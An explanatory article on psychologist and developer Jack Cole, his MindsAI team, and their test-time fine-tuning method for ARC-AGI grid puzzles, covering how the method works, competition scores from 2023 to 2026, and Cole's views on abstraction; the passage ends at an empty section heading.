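# Jack Cole on test-time fine-tuning and what the ARC-AGI puzzles measure

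## Who Jack Cole is and what the ARC puzzles test

Jack Cole is a clinical psychologist and app developer who co-founded MindsAI, a small team that led competitions on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2023 and 2024. ARC is a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a machine learns something new from a few examples. MindsAI continued training a neural network on each new puzzle before answering it, a method Cole and his teammate Mohamed Osman call test-time fine-tuning (TTFT).

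People are interested in Cole's opinions mostly because of his work on test-time fine-tuning. In *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on that year's competition, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) wrote that they first saw Cole and Osman use the technique in 2023, and that the team's example led many others to build their own versions. Cole, who came to the subject from outside academic AI research, also has views on what the puzzles reveal about language models and general intelligence.

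In his profiles, Cole says he divides his time between private practice as a psychologist and Mindware Consulting, which makes brain-training games, puzzle games and self-help apps. On OpenAI's community forum, where he posts as jackcole, he gives his title as president of the company. He puts the apps' downloads at over 30 million. The most popular is *Mind Games*. One edition, *Mind Games Pro*, has exercises based partly on cognitive tasks and uses principles of standardised testing to convert players' scores to a comparison scale, so Cole was familiar with measuring mental skills through short puzzles.

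Cole writes on the OpenAI forum that he hopes to contribute, through testing, training algorithms or theory, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He also posts as Jack_Cole on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases its approach to AI on the brain, where he says that the study of the mind and of AI can inform each other. He lists language models, fine-tuning and AGI as his interests on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where he has published three models and a large dataset for ARC.

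### MindsAI and Tufa Labs

Osman worked with Cole on the 2023 entry, and Michael Hodel joined them for 2024. Hodel was already well known among ARC competitors. He had written a small programming language for grid transformations, which improved the programs that search for a puzzle's rule, and Re-ARC, which generates unlimited new instances of the 400 public training puzzles. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed all three in 2024. According to the episode notes, which VoiceRank reproduces, Cole and Osman explained the language model and its training, and Hodel discussed generating new puzzles. TTFT appears in the notes as "active inference", the team's earlier name for it.

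By March 2025, when Machine Learning Street Talk released an interview with Osman, the team had joined Tufa Labs, a new research lab in Zurich that Benjamin Crouzier founded. Cole and Osman describe MindsAI as the lab's core research team. The team competed that year as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", according to the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the competitions.

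Some of Tufa Labs' work on ARC is done by people other than Cole. Machine Learning Street Talk's episode *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) introduces the lab's team for the newest version of the test as Crouzier, Jeroen Cottaar, Dries Smit, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar. The podcast discloses in its notes to that episode that Tufa Labs sponsors it. The sponsorship matters because the show is one of the main places where the team has explained its work.

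### How an ARC task works

An ARC task begins with a few solved examples, called demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the correct output grid. A grid can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then receives one or more test inputs and has to produce the matching outputs without being told the rule.

Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, give an easy example with three demonstration pairs. The inputs contain a few isolated coloured cells. In the outputs, every red cell has gained four yellow cells, one touching each corner, and every blue cell has gained four orange cells, one touching each side. Cyan and magenta cells don't change. The test input has coloured cells in new places, and the solver must draw the right pattern around each.

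Cole and Osman state the general problem as follows. A task supplies demonstration pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where n is usually between two and six. The solver must infer a function f such that

f(xⱼ) = yⱼ for every j from 1 to n,

and then apply f to the test input.

Many functions meet that condition. One stores the three outputs from the example above and returns a blank grid for any other input, so it fits every demonstration pair but is useless on the test. Another adds yellow corners to red cells only in the positions where red appeared in the demonstrations. People dismiss such rules without noticing, because they expect a simple rule that carries over to new grids. Cole and Osman say that a network needs this preference for simpler transformations, among other habits, before it can do well. They also point out that even a few basic concepts allow a nearly infinite number of transformations.

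An output counts only if every cell is correct, so an attempt that takes the right approach but gets one cell wrong earns no credit. The solver may submit two attempts for each test input. If a program gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a single attempt would be fully correct about 37% of the time on a 10-by-10 grid and less than 2% of the time on a 20-by-20 grid.

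The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones. The private test set stays hidden so that nobody can train on its answers, and Cole and Osman report that it is harder than the public evaluation set. In mid-2024 the organisers added a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks for commercial models that run on their owners' computers. These puzzles have to be sent over the internet, which creates some risk of a leak. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

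### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The strict secrecy follows from what Chollet wanted to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much relevant practice it had (its experience), and how far the new situations differ from the practised ones (the generalisation difficulty). Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

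An ordinary exam cannot distinguish between these players. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the score then hides how well the system generalises by itself. At an event in October 2024, Chollet compared skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as needed (Knoop and Chollet, 2024, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*).

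Chollet therefore wanted tasks where stored knowledge would help little. Each ARC task follows its own logic, and none depends on language or facts about the world. The solver needs only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, notions that children acquire very early: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and enclosure. Since we can assume that both people and machines have these notions or can get them from the training tasks, a difference in score should reflect a difference in learning.

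The first version fell short of this in practice. A review of all the entries to the 2020 competition found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, took this to mean that nearly half the tasks might be solvable with computing power and little abstraction. They also worried that the same 100 private tasks had been used in four competitions, during which entrants received roughly 10,000 scores. Each score revealed very little, but a team that kept changing its program and checking its score could gradually fit the program to those particular tasks.

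A newer problem affects the public data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them until few of the hidden ones are really unfamiliar. The foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that models had absorbed ARC material. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code, yet the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much this raised its score.

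### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids and demonstration pairs but makes the rules harder to find by brute force. Many tasks combine several rules or require steps that each depend on the one before. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people, and the evaluation sets include only tasks that at least two of them solved. They also matched the difficulty of the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets, so that average human accuracy on the three sets differed by no more than one percentage point.

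ARC-AGI-3 followed in 2026 and abandoned the earlier format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. Each task is now a small game on a 64-by-64 grid of up to 16 colours, in which the player moves by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. There are 25 public games. Another 110 are hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The designers deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

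The foundation also changes the scoring. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with the number a fairly typical successful human tester needed, h. The score is (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for using fewer actions than the human. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25% for that level; if it took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning inside the model doesn't lower the score.

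The change of format matters a great deal for Cole's method, because TTFT makes its training data from a task's demonstration pairs and ARC-AGI-3 supplies none. A system has to gather its own evidence by playing, and every exploratory move lowers its score.

### Weights, training and in-context learning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its weights, and a modern language model has millions or billions of them. Training means changing the weights so that the outputs improve. The network produces an answer, a formula measures the error, and a procedure called an optimiser nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the step is

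new w = w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w),

where w is a weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. Training repeats this step over a great many examples.

Pre-training here means all the training a network receives before it is given the test tasks. For a language model, most of this training consists of predicting missing or upcoming text. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the existing weights and uses a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. A developer might fine-tune a general language model on medical records or on ARC puzzles written out as rows of digits.

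After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model is said to be frozen. A frozen model can still respond to patterns in its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "cat becomes tac, dog becomes god, sun becomes", a capable model will continue with "nus". To solve an ARC task, a frozen model has to pick up the rule from the demonstration pairs in the same way, while it processes them.

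Whether this amounts to learning is disputed. At the October 2024 event, Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve programs they have already memorised. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said the models of the time could decode it for shifts that are common online but failed with unusual ones. The foundation has since said, in *ARC-AGI-3*, that systems which reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, showed the first signs of fluid intelligence (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems) in language-based models.

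Cole and Osman also want strong in-context learning and designed their network to encourage it. But they treat the optimiser as part of the solver, so a new task's demonstration pairs can change the network's weights before it answers.

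## How test-time fine-tuning solves a puzzle, step by step

The puzzle with yellow corners and orange sides shows how Cole and Osman use the optimiser. It has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and one test input. The system in their 2025 paper starts with a network that has already been trained at length. It trains the network further on questions made from A, B and C, then uses it to predict the test output several times. The system chooses which grids to submit by a vote among the predictions.

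### How the network reads a task

Cole and Osman write each grid as text, row by row, with one symbol per cell. If 0 stands for black and 1 for blue, a black 3-by-3 grid with a blue diagonal becomes 100, 010, 001. They give the network the demonstration pairs and the test input as one sequence, and it generates the missing output grid in the same notation.

The network is LongT5, a language model that Google researchers designed for long texts. Its encoder converts the input into numbers that represent each symbol in its context. Its decoder then writes the answer one symbol at a time, using those numbers and the symbols it has already written.

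Most chatbots run on decoder-only models, in which each symbol can receive information only from the symbols before it. This restriction, called causal masking, is awkward for ARC because an input grid comes before its output grid. The model has to represent the red cells in A's input without any information about the yellow corners in A's output. An encoder has no such restriction, so every grid can affect how the network represents every other grid from the start.

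Cole and Osman found that their network did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size. They think the two-way flow of information is probably the main reason, but they could not run the experiments that would separate its effect from that of other differences between the architectures.

Other teams' experience doesn't settle the matter either. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system built on LongT5. When the team switched to it from a decoder-only model about five times as large, their competition score rose from 5% to 7%. This supports the same conclusion but has the same problem of interpretation. The encoder is clearly not essential. For the 2024 competition, Guillermo Barbadillo reconstructed the MindsAI method from interviews, as he describes in *Solution Summary*. He used a small decoder-only model,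 and fine-tuning at test time still tripled the number of private tasks it solved.

LongT5 processes the whole input at once, but information from distant grids reaches each cell only in condensed form. Symbols draw information from one another through a calculation called attention. If every symbol attends to every other, the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length. Four demonstration pairs and a test input, all with full-size grids, contain 8,100 cells, which would mean over 65 million comparisons in each layer of the network. LongT5 does less work by having each symbol attend directly to its neighbours in the sequence and to short summaries of the rest. In the version that Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues used, the neighbourhood extends 1,024 symbols in each direction and each summary covers four symbols.

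### Training before the test

Cole and Osman start from a pre-trained LongT5 and train it much further before giving it any test task. They include a lot of code in this training, citing several studies that link training on code to better reasoning, even on problems in ordinary language. Code also gives the model practice in using context, since a variable's meaning depends on what the program did with it earlier.

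The rest of the mixture includes short stories, reading comprehension, mathematics, science questions and reasoning about pictures. In one set of exercises, the network translates a simple grid between an image file, rows of symbols, an English description and code.

Other exercises are much closer to ARC. Cole and Osman generate puzzles from mathematical equations and from cellular automata, simple rules that update each cell according to its neighbours. In repair puzzles, the network restores a damaged pattern, which trains it on symmetry, shapes, progressions and counting. The team also uses altered copies of the public ARC tasks and, since early 2024, the extra instances that Hodel's Re-ARC produces.

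Cole and Osman deliberately overspecify their generated puzzles, so the examples contain more evidence than a solver needs to find the rule. If the examples fitted two rules equally well, the network could reduce its average error only by favouring the one that was more common in training. The extra evidence ensures that the examples always determine the answer, so training rewards the network for using them. The network has to rely on the examples because a new ARC task may follow a rule that was rare or absent in training.

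The network also learns to name the functions that generated some of the puzzles. These puzzles use text strings instead of grids and draw on 100 operations. One might reverse each string and then double its last letter. A network that gets one letter wrong may have found the right operations but carried them out badly, or it may have failed to find the rule. The names give the optimiser a separate measure of whether the network identified the operations.

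Two other teams tested similar extra exercises, though not naming functions, and got modest gains. Barbadillo trained his model to invent new input grids for a task as well as to solve it, and the share of correct predictions rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues had their network fill in hidden parts of grids, which raised their competition score from 25% to 27%.

Generating more puzzles does not always help. Barbadillo tried adding puzzles from a collection of 400,000 that a language model had helped to write, and saw no significant improvement. He suspects they contained little that was new compared with the original ARC tasks.

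### Turning the examples into practice questions

The test-time stage begins when the system receives the corner puzzle. The system can't train on the test input because it doesn't have the answer, so it makes practice questions from A, B and C, whose answers it has. For example, it presents A and B as solved examples, gives the input of C as the question, and holds back the output of C to check the prediction. Doing this for each pair in turn produces three practice questions.

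Three questions are very few to train on, so the system varies them. It can rotate a whole task by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with or without a mirror flip, which gives eight versions. It can also change the order of the two remaining examples. The number of variations is therefore

3 held-out pairs × 8 rotations and flips × 2 orders = 48.

A task with n demonstration pairs gives 8 × n! versions, so a task with two pairs gives 16 and a task with four gives 192.

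The system can multiply the number of versions by relabelling the colours. Ten colours can be rearranged in 10! (3,628,800) ways, but many of those rearrangements look identical if a task uses fewer colours. The corner puzzle uses seven, counting the black background, which leaves 604,800 distinct ways to colour each of the 48 versions.

Every grid in a version has to change in the same way. If red becomes green in the question, it must become green in the examples and the answer too. The colours in the rule then change, but cells of one colour still gain four corners and cells of another still gain four sides. Changing the colours discourages the network from relying on details that don't matter, such as which colour gains corners.

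The system now trains on these questions in the ordinary way. As the decoder writes a practice answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The error for the whole answer is

error = −Σ log p(correct symbol),

where the sum runs over every symbol in the correct grid. A correct symbol with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the error, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The optimiser then adjusts the weights, and the process repeats with another version.

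Cole and Osman's network adapts to each task in this way. Barbadillo, who also used test-time fine-tuning, trained a separate copy of his model for each of the 100 private tasks, with about 300 steps per task and one practice question per step. He chose these settings largely because they let the model learn quickly within the competition's time limit.

Occasionally, the remaining examples don't contain enough information to answer a practice question. If only C contained a blue cell, A and B wouldn't show that blue cells gain orange sides. Training on C could still help, because the updated weights can retain some information about blue cells for the real test.

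### Which weights to change

Cole and Osman update all the network's weights during this stage. A popular lighter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights, the adapted table is

W′ = W + αBA,

where B and A are much narrower tables and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and therefore a million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain only 16,000 adjustable numbers between them.

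Cole and Osman updated every weight mainly because this was simple and reliable, and they accept that lighter methods might also work. Later systems suggest that lighter methods do work. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues used LoRA with the narrow tables just described, partly because they believed it would stop the network from memorising the few examples. Barbadillo also used LoRA, and found no significant improvement from full fine-tuning when he trained his model before the test. These results don't show which method would have been best for Cole and Osman's network, but they do show that TTFT doesn't require changing every weight.

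### Predicting the answer

After the practice, the network receives the real question with all three demonstration pairs restored. It writes the output grid symbol by symbol, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next symbol, cannot go back and correct the mistake.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers at once. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to black for the first cell and 0.4 to yellow. If the first cell is black, the best choice for the second cell has a probability of 0.5. If it is yellow, the best choice has a probability of 0.9. The two beginnings then have these overall probabilities:

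black first: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

yellow first: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Greedy decoding would have rejected yellow immediately, but a search that keeps both beginnings finds that it leads to the more probable answer.

Cole and Osman argue that beam search works especially well for ARC because each task has only one correct output. After a wrong beginning, the network's predictions should become increasingly uncertain, which lowers the overall probability of that output. They acknowledge that models sometimes assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and beam search can then keep it.

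Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues compared beam search with greedy decoding on 177 puzzles of their own. The correct grid appeared among the candidates for 69% of the puzzles with beam search and 49% with greedy decoding. The final score rose only from 43% to 46%, because the system often failed to choose the correct candidate.

### Voting with AIRV

Cole and Osman use AIRV to choose an answer. The system makes rotated and flipped copies of the task, predicts an answer to each, returns the answers to the original orientation and counts how often each grid occurs. The same grid can occur several times, unlike in a single beam search, which lists different candidates.

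The copies are equivalent for a person but not for the network. Two cells side by side are next to each other in the text, while a cell and the one below it are a whole row apart. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees swaps these distances, so a line that is hard to follow in one copy may be easier in another.

Suppose the system tries all eight orientations of the corner puzzle. Three copies produce the correct grid and the other five produce five different wrong grids. The votes are

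3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1,

so the correct grid wins even though most of the predictions are wrong. Cole and Osman expect this pattern to be common in a reasonably capable network, since there are many ways to get a grid wrong and only one way to get it right.

The vote is less reliable when wrong predictions match. If four of the five wrong predictions were identical, that wrong grid would win by four votes to three, though the correct grid would still be submitted as the second of the two attempts. But if only two predictions were right and the other six formed two groups of three identical grids, both attempts would be wrong. This is a real danger when the network misunderstands the rule, because rotating the task may not correct the misunderstanding.

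Choosing among candidate grids by a method other than voting can help. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues rotated and flipped each candidate together with the task, then added up the log probabilities the network gave it in all eight orientations. This scored about four percentage points higher than ranking by votes. Barbadillo trained a model to pick the best candidate, and it beat voting on public tasks when the solver's weights stayed fixed. But it didn't improve his competition score, possibly because TTFT had already changed the kinds of mistakes the solver made.

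According to ARC Prize (2025), the MindsAI team's entry that year still combined TTFT with predictions from altered copies of each task. It also used tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the system divides text into the units the network processes.

### Why the extra training helps

Cole and Osman give two reasons why TTFT helps. One is reframing, their term for correcting a wrong first reading of the puzzle, which TTFT can do. In their example, a solver looks for the thinnest line in a grid when it should look for the line that crosses no other. A network that represents the lines mainly by their thickness may lose the information about where they cross. Further processing of that representation won't recover it, so the network has to process the grids again in a different way.

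The practice questions can change how the network represents the lines. If the thinnest line is the wrong answer in C, the network makes a large error when C is the question, and the optimiser changes the weights in response. This works only if at least one demonstration pair contradicts the wrong reading. If the thinnest line is also the uncrossed one in every pair, the practice answers will all be correct and TTFT will have no error to correct.

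Cole and Osman compare this with research on how language models use long prompts. Models often fail to use information in the middle of a prompt, and they do better when the question appears at both the beginning and the end. These findings make it plausible that a network processes the same material better once it has the right framing, but they are indirect evidence about what TTFT does.

The second reason is that practice on a puzzle's rule can make the network more precise. A network may find the right rule but get a pixel or two wrong when it draws the answer, which Cole and Osman attribute to its limited depth or capacity. Small improvements matter a great deal. In the earlier 10-by-10 example, raising the accuracy of each cell from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance of a perfect grid from 37% to 90%.

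Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues found that most of their system's wrong answers had nearly every cell right, and concluded that it often learned most of the rule. That may overstate what it learned, because a solver can get most cells right without finding any of the rule. In a 10-by-10 version of the corner puzzle with one red cell and one blue cell, only eight cells change, so returning the input unchanged would get 92% of the cells right.

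Their test without TTFT is more informative. The correct grid appeared among the candidates for only 30% of puzzles, down from 69%, and the final score fell from 46% to 14%. The extra training therefore helps the network produce correct answers it would otherwise miss, and also makes them easier to select. Both reframing and greater precision could have this effect, and this test can't be used to distinguish between them.

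### What the method requires

TTFT needs at least two demonstration pairs to work as described, one to hide for the practice question and another to give the network an example to follow.

Test-time fine-tuning also takes computing time for every new task, whereas a frozen model can predict without further training. Cole and Osman report results under a limit of two hours for 100 tasks on one graphics processor, or about 72 seconds per task. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues needed about 49 seconds per task on eight much faster processors, and more than 60% of that time went to test-time training.

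The short training at test time also relies on the long training before it. Cole and Osman argue that pre-training on ARC-like puzzles gives the network habits it could not learn from a few practice questions, such as checking a possible rule against every example. They suggest that with enough training, the network's early layers learn these habits, so the later layers can adapt to a new task. This is a hypothesis based partly on studies of how other networks learn.

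A system called CompressARC can solve some puzzles without any earlier training. Its network has only 76,000 weights, which start at random values, and it trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. ARC Prize reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. Cole and Osman's system could not have spent that long on each task, since 100 tasks would have taken more than 33 hours.

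## What the method scored in tests and competitions

Cole and Osman tested their method on the 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They ran their trained network first without test-time techniques, then with AIRV, and then with both TTFT and AIRV. Each run stayed within the competition's two-hour limit on one P100 graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They repeated the comparison with a smaller and a larger version of LongT5, but lacked the computing power to train these on more than about a tenth of the data.

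| Network | No test-time technique | AIRV | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, all the training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Cole and Osman report a boost of up to 260% from AIRV and a further 300% from TTFT. These figures are ratios of the base network's scores (13/5 = 2.6 and 39/13 = 3), so the increases are 160% and 200%, or 8 and 26 percentage points. Points are the better guide because a ratio can make a small gain look impressive when the starting score is low. For example, TTFT multiplied the small network's score by 2.4, but the network solved only seven more tasks.

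With 100 tasks, luck also has a noticeable effect on each score. If p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks, the standard error (roughly how far a score tends to stray by chance) is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.39 × 0.61/100) ≈ 0.05.

The 39% score has a standard error of about 5 points, so an equally able network could easily have scored 34% or 44% on another 100 tasks of the same kind. The jump from 13% to 39% is much too large to be luck. But without TTFT, the large network beat the base network by only 5 points, which could well be luck. Cole and Osman rely on this lead to conclude that, without TTFT, a larger network helps more than longer training on ARC puzzles.

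TTFT added 26 points to the base network's score, but only 7 to the small one's and 8 to the large one's. Cole and Osman think the base network gained more because its longer training had prepared it to learn from new tasks. The large network also trains more slowly, so it may have had less practice within the two hours. They think speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the small network also gained less than the base network. That is fair, but the small network may have been too weak to benefit much. A base network trained on a tenth of the data would have been a much cleaner comparison.

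Cole and Osman also report no run with TTFT but without AIRV, so we can't tell how much the voting still adds once the network has adapted to a task. The gain from AIRV alone is uncertain too. The runs with AIRV used beam search, which they don't mention for the plain runs, so some of the rise from 5 to 13 may have come from beam search. They also say training on code helped more than training on ordinary language, but give no scores for this.

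### An independent test at MIT

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT tested the technique in more detail in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They used decoder-only Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They first fine-tuned each model on artificial puzzles similar to ARC. For each test task, they then trained a separate LoRA correction on up to 250 practice questions of the kind Cole and Osman use.

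To compare designs, the team chose 80 tasks from the public evaluation set, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. They changed one component at a time and kept the others fixed.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the solved examples inside each question | 26 |
| Lower-precision weights, to save memory | 26 |
| One LoRA correction shared by all the tasks | 22 |
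| Practice questions without solved examples | 18 |
| No rotations, colour changes or other transformations | 13 |
| No TTFT | 5 |

Test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) raised the number of tasks solved almost sixfold. The three-task differences at the top of the table could be due to chance, but the transformations clearly matter.

The solved examples inside each practice question matter too. They let the model practise finding the rule from examples, as it must on the real question. If they are removed, the model has to produce the output from the input alone, so it can learn the rule only by storing it in its weights. The drop from 29 to 18 suggests that TTFT works partly by improving in-context learning on the task. This fits how Cole and Osman chose to train, with in-context learning first and adapting the weights afterwards.

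Cole and Osman emphasise that each task needs its own framing, but a single correction trained on all the tasks together still solved 17 of the 24 extra tasks that TTFT solved. Much of the benefit may come from getting used to the test tasks in general. Alternatively, the shared correction may have had room for many separate rules, since it trained on every task's demonstration pairs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

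The model with 8 billion weights scored 53% on the full public evaluation set of 400 tasks. Combining it with program synthesis raised the score to 61.9%, about the human average on those tasks. The team had far more computing time than Cole and Osman. 100 tasks took about 12 hours on an A100, a much faster processor than the P100.

Scores on public tasks tend to be higher than scores on hidden ones. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a joint entry from MIT and Cornell University scored 47.5% on 100 semi-private tasks and 62.8% on public ones. The public tasks may be easier, or the models may have seen some of them in training. Such exposure is less of a problem for the comparison between 5 and 29 tasks, because the model had the same earlier training with and without TTFT.

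Akyürek and colleagues credit Cole's team with reporting "promising results" from test-time training on ARC, but trace the general idea to earlier work, including a 2020 method for image recognition. Cole and Osman call the MIT work a replication of their approach. It does support their main claim, using a different kind of network and a lighter way of changing the weights. Barbadillo got a similar gain with a reconstruction of the method, which is further evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one team's code.

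### From the ARCathon to ARC Prize 2024

Cole and Osman report that an early version of the method took first place in the 2023 ARCathon. Chollet ran the contest with Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos.

By June 2024, when ARC Prize began its first competition, MindsAI held the record on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* gives its score as 34%, while ARC Prize gives it as 33%. Within a week, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 51% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but on part of the public evaluation set, so the two scores weren't comparable. ARC Prize later listed his method at 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set.

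MindsAI's score on the private tasks kept rising. The 39% in Cole and Osman's table came from an earlier version of their method. Their best version had more optimisations and was trained longer on ARC puzzles. When the competition closed on 10 November, the team led with 55.5%. The ARChitects came second with 53.5%, and Barbadillo and another entrant tied at 40%.

A lead of two points on 100 tasks is too small to show that MindsAI had the better system. The rise from 33% to 55.5% is much larger, but some of it may come from gradual fitting to the same 100 tasks, a problem that worried the organisers.

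ARC Prize also ran a secondary leaderboard that allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget. The best entry there, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. MindsAI reached a similar score with far less computing power, but on a different set of tasks. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the scores don't establish which system was more accurate.

Cole and Osman report a best result of 58% for 2024, citing ARC Prize's website. They don't explain why this differs from the 55.5% in the organisers' December announcement. The lower figure is the one to compare with the other teams' competition scores.

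### Why the highest score won no prize

MindsAI did not publish its code. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), teams had until 24 November to release their solutions, and only open-source entries could win prizes or appear on the final leaderboard. The ARChitects therefore won the first prize of $25,000.

When the competition began, ARC Prize explained that winners had to put fully reproducible methods and code in the public domain, to counterbalance the secrecy of leading AI companies. If someone solved the test privately, the competition would continue until someone else reproduced the work openly.

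Cole and Osman's paper gives no reason for withholding the code. ARC Prize took the decision as a sign that its incentives did not suit well-funded research startups, and promised to redesign its leaderboards for 2025. This is the organisers' interpretation, but a company that expects its method to be valuable does have little reason to give it away for $25,000.

The secrecy also hindered other researchers, who could check the score but had to reconstruct the method from interviews and short descriptions. In 2025, the team published both its paper and the code for that year's entry. ARC Prize gave the paper an honourable mention. For 2026, ARC Prize still required official competitors to share reproducible methods.

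### Results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The 2025 competition used the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and scores fell sharply. MindsAI came third with 12.64% on the private set and won $5,000. NVARC won with 24.03%, and the ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

Another leaderboard, also titled *ARC Prize 2025*, lists MindsAI third as well, but at 15.42% and behind Giotto.ai and the ARChitects. The prize table labels its scores as private-set results, so its 12.64% for MindsAI is the right figure to compare with NVARC's 24.03%.

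MindsAI lost to teams that had adopted similar methods. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry, which also trained at test time, and added a lot of artificial training data. The result is good evidence that test-time training remained useful on the harder tasks, but the method gave MindsAI no advantage once others were using it. NVARC's extra data may explain part of its lead, although the final scores alone can't show how much.

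Cole also had a small part in Tufa Labs' first success with ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists him as an adviser and reviewer for StochasticGoose, which won a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025. Dries Smit was the lead developer of the system, which completed 18 levels across three private games and scored 12.58%, against 6.71% for the runner-up.

StochasticGoose is weak evidence about general learning ability. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's interview with the Tufa team describe it as a brute-force search that tried only actions that changed the screen. Its performance collapsed once the organisers introduced unseen games and began scoring efficiency.

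Tufa Labs did much better in the 2026 competition, whose results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the lab came second on ARC-AGI-2 behind Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25% on the private set. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Four teams passed 85%, so Tufa Labs must have scored between 85% and 91.25%.

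Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

The evidence here is not enough to credit these results to Cole or to TTFT. Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to "test-time adaptation", a broad term that could include TTFT, but does not name any members of the Tufa team or describe its methods. Cole is also not among the five team members Machine Learning Street Talk introduces, though he could have contributed without appearing in the interview.

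More is known about The Duck, the lab's entry that won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as a language model that plays by writing and running Python code. It uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, and can examine the game as an image, as a grid of symbols or by zooming in on one region. During a game, the system discards the oldest messages so that the model never runs out of space for new ones.

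The Tufa team credited its gains to using images and better base models, and found that hand-built tools made the model perform worse. ARC Prize's description of The Duck includes no training at test time. The team had until 2 November to change its system, so the winning entry may have worked differently.

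## Cole's views on abstraction, language models and general intelligence

Cole set out his position most fully in the 2025 paper with Osman, so the arguments below belong to both of them unless only one is named. They argue that deep learning can form the new abstractions ARC demands, as long as training continues during the test. The paper doesn't cover continual learning (improving from experience after release), AI risk or when AGI might arrive. It also contains no comment on OpenAI's o3 or ARC-AGI-2, though both came out before it. Cole's views on these subjects are therefore unclear.

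### Where new abstractions come from

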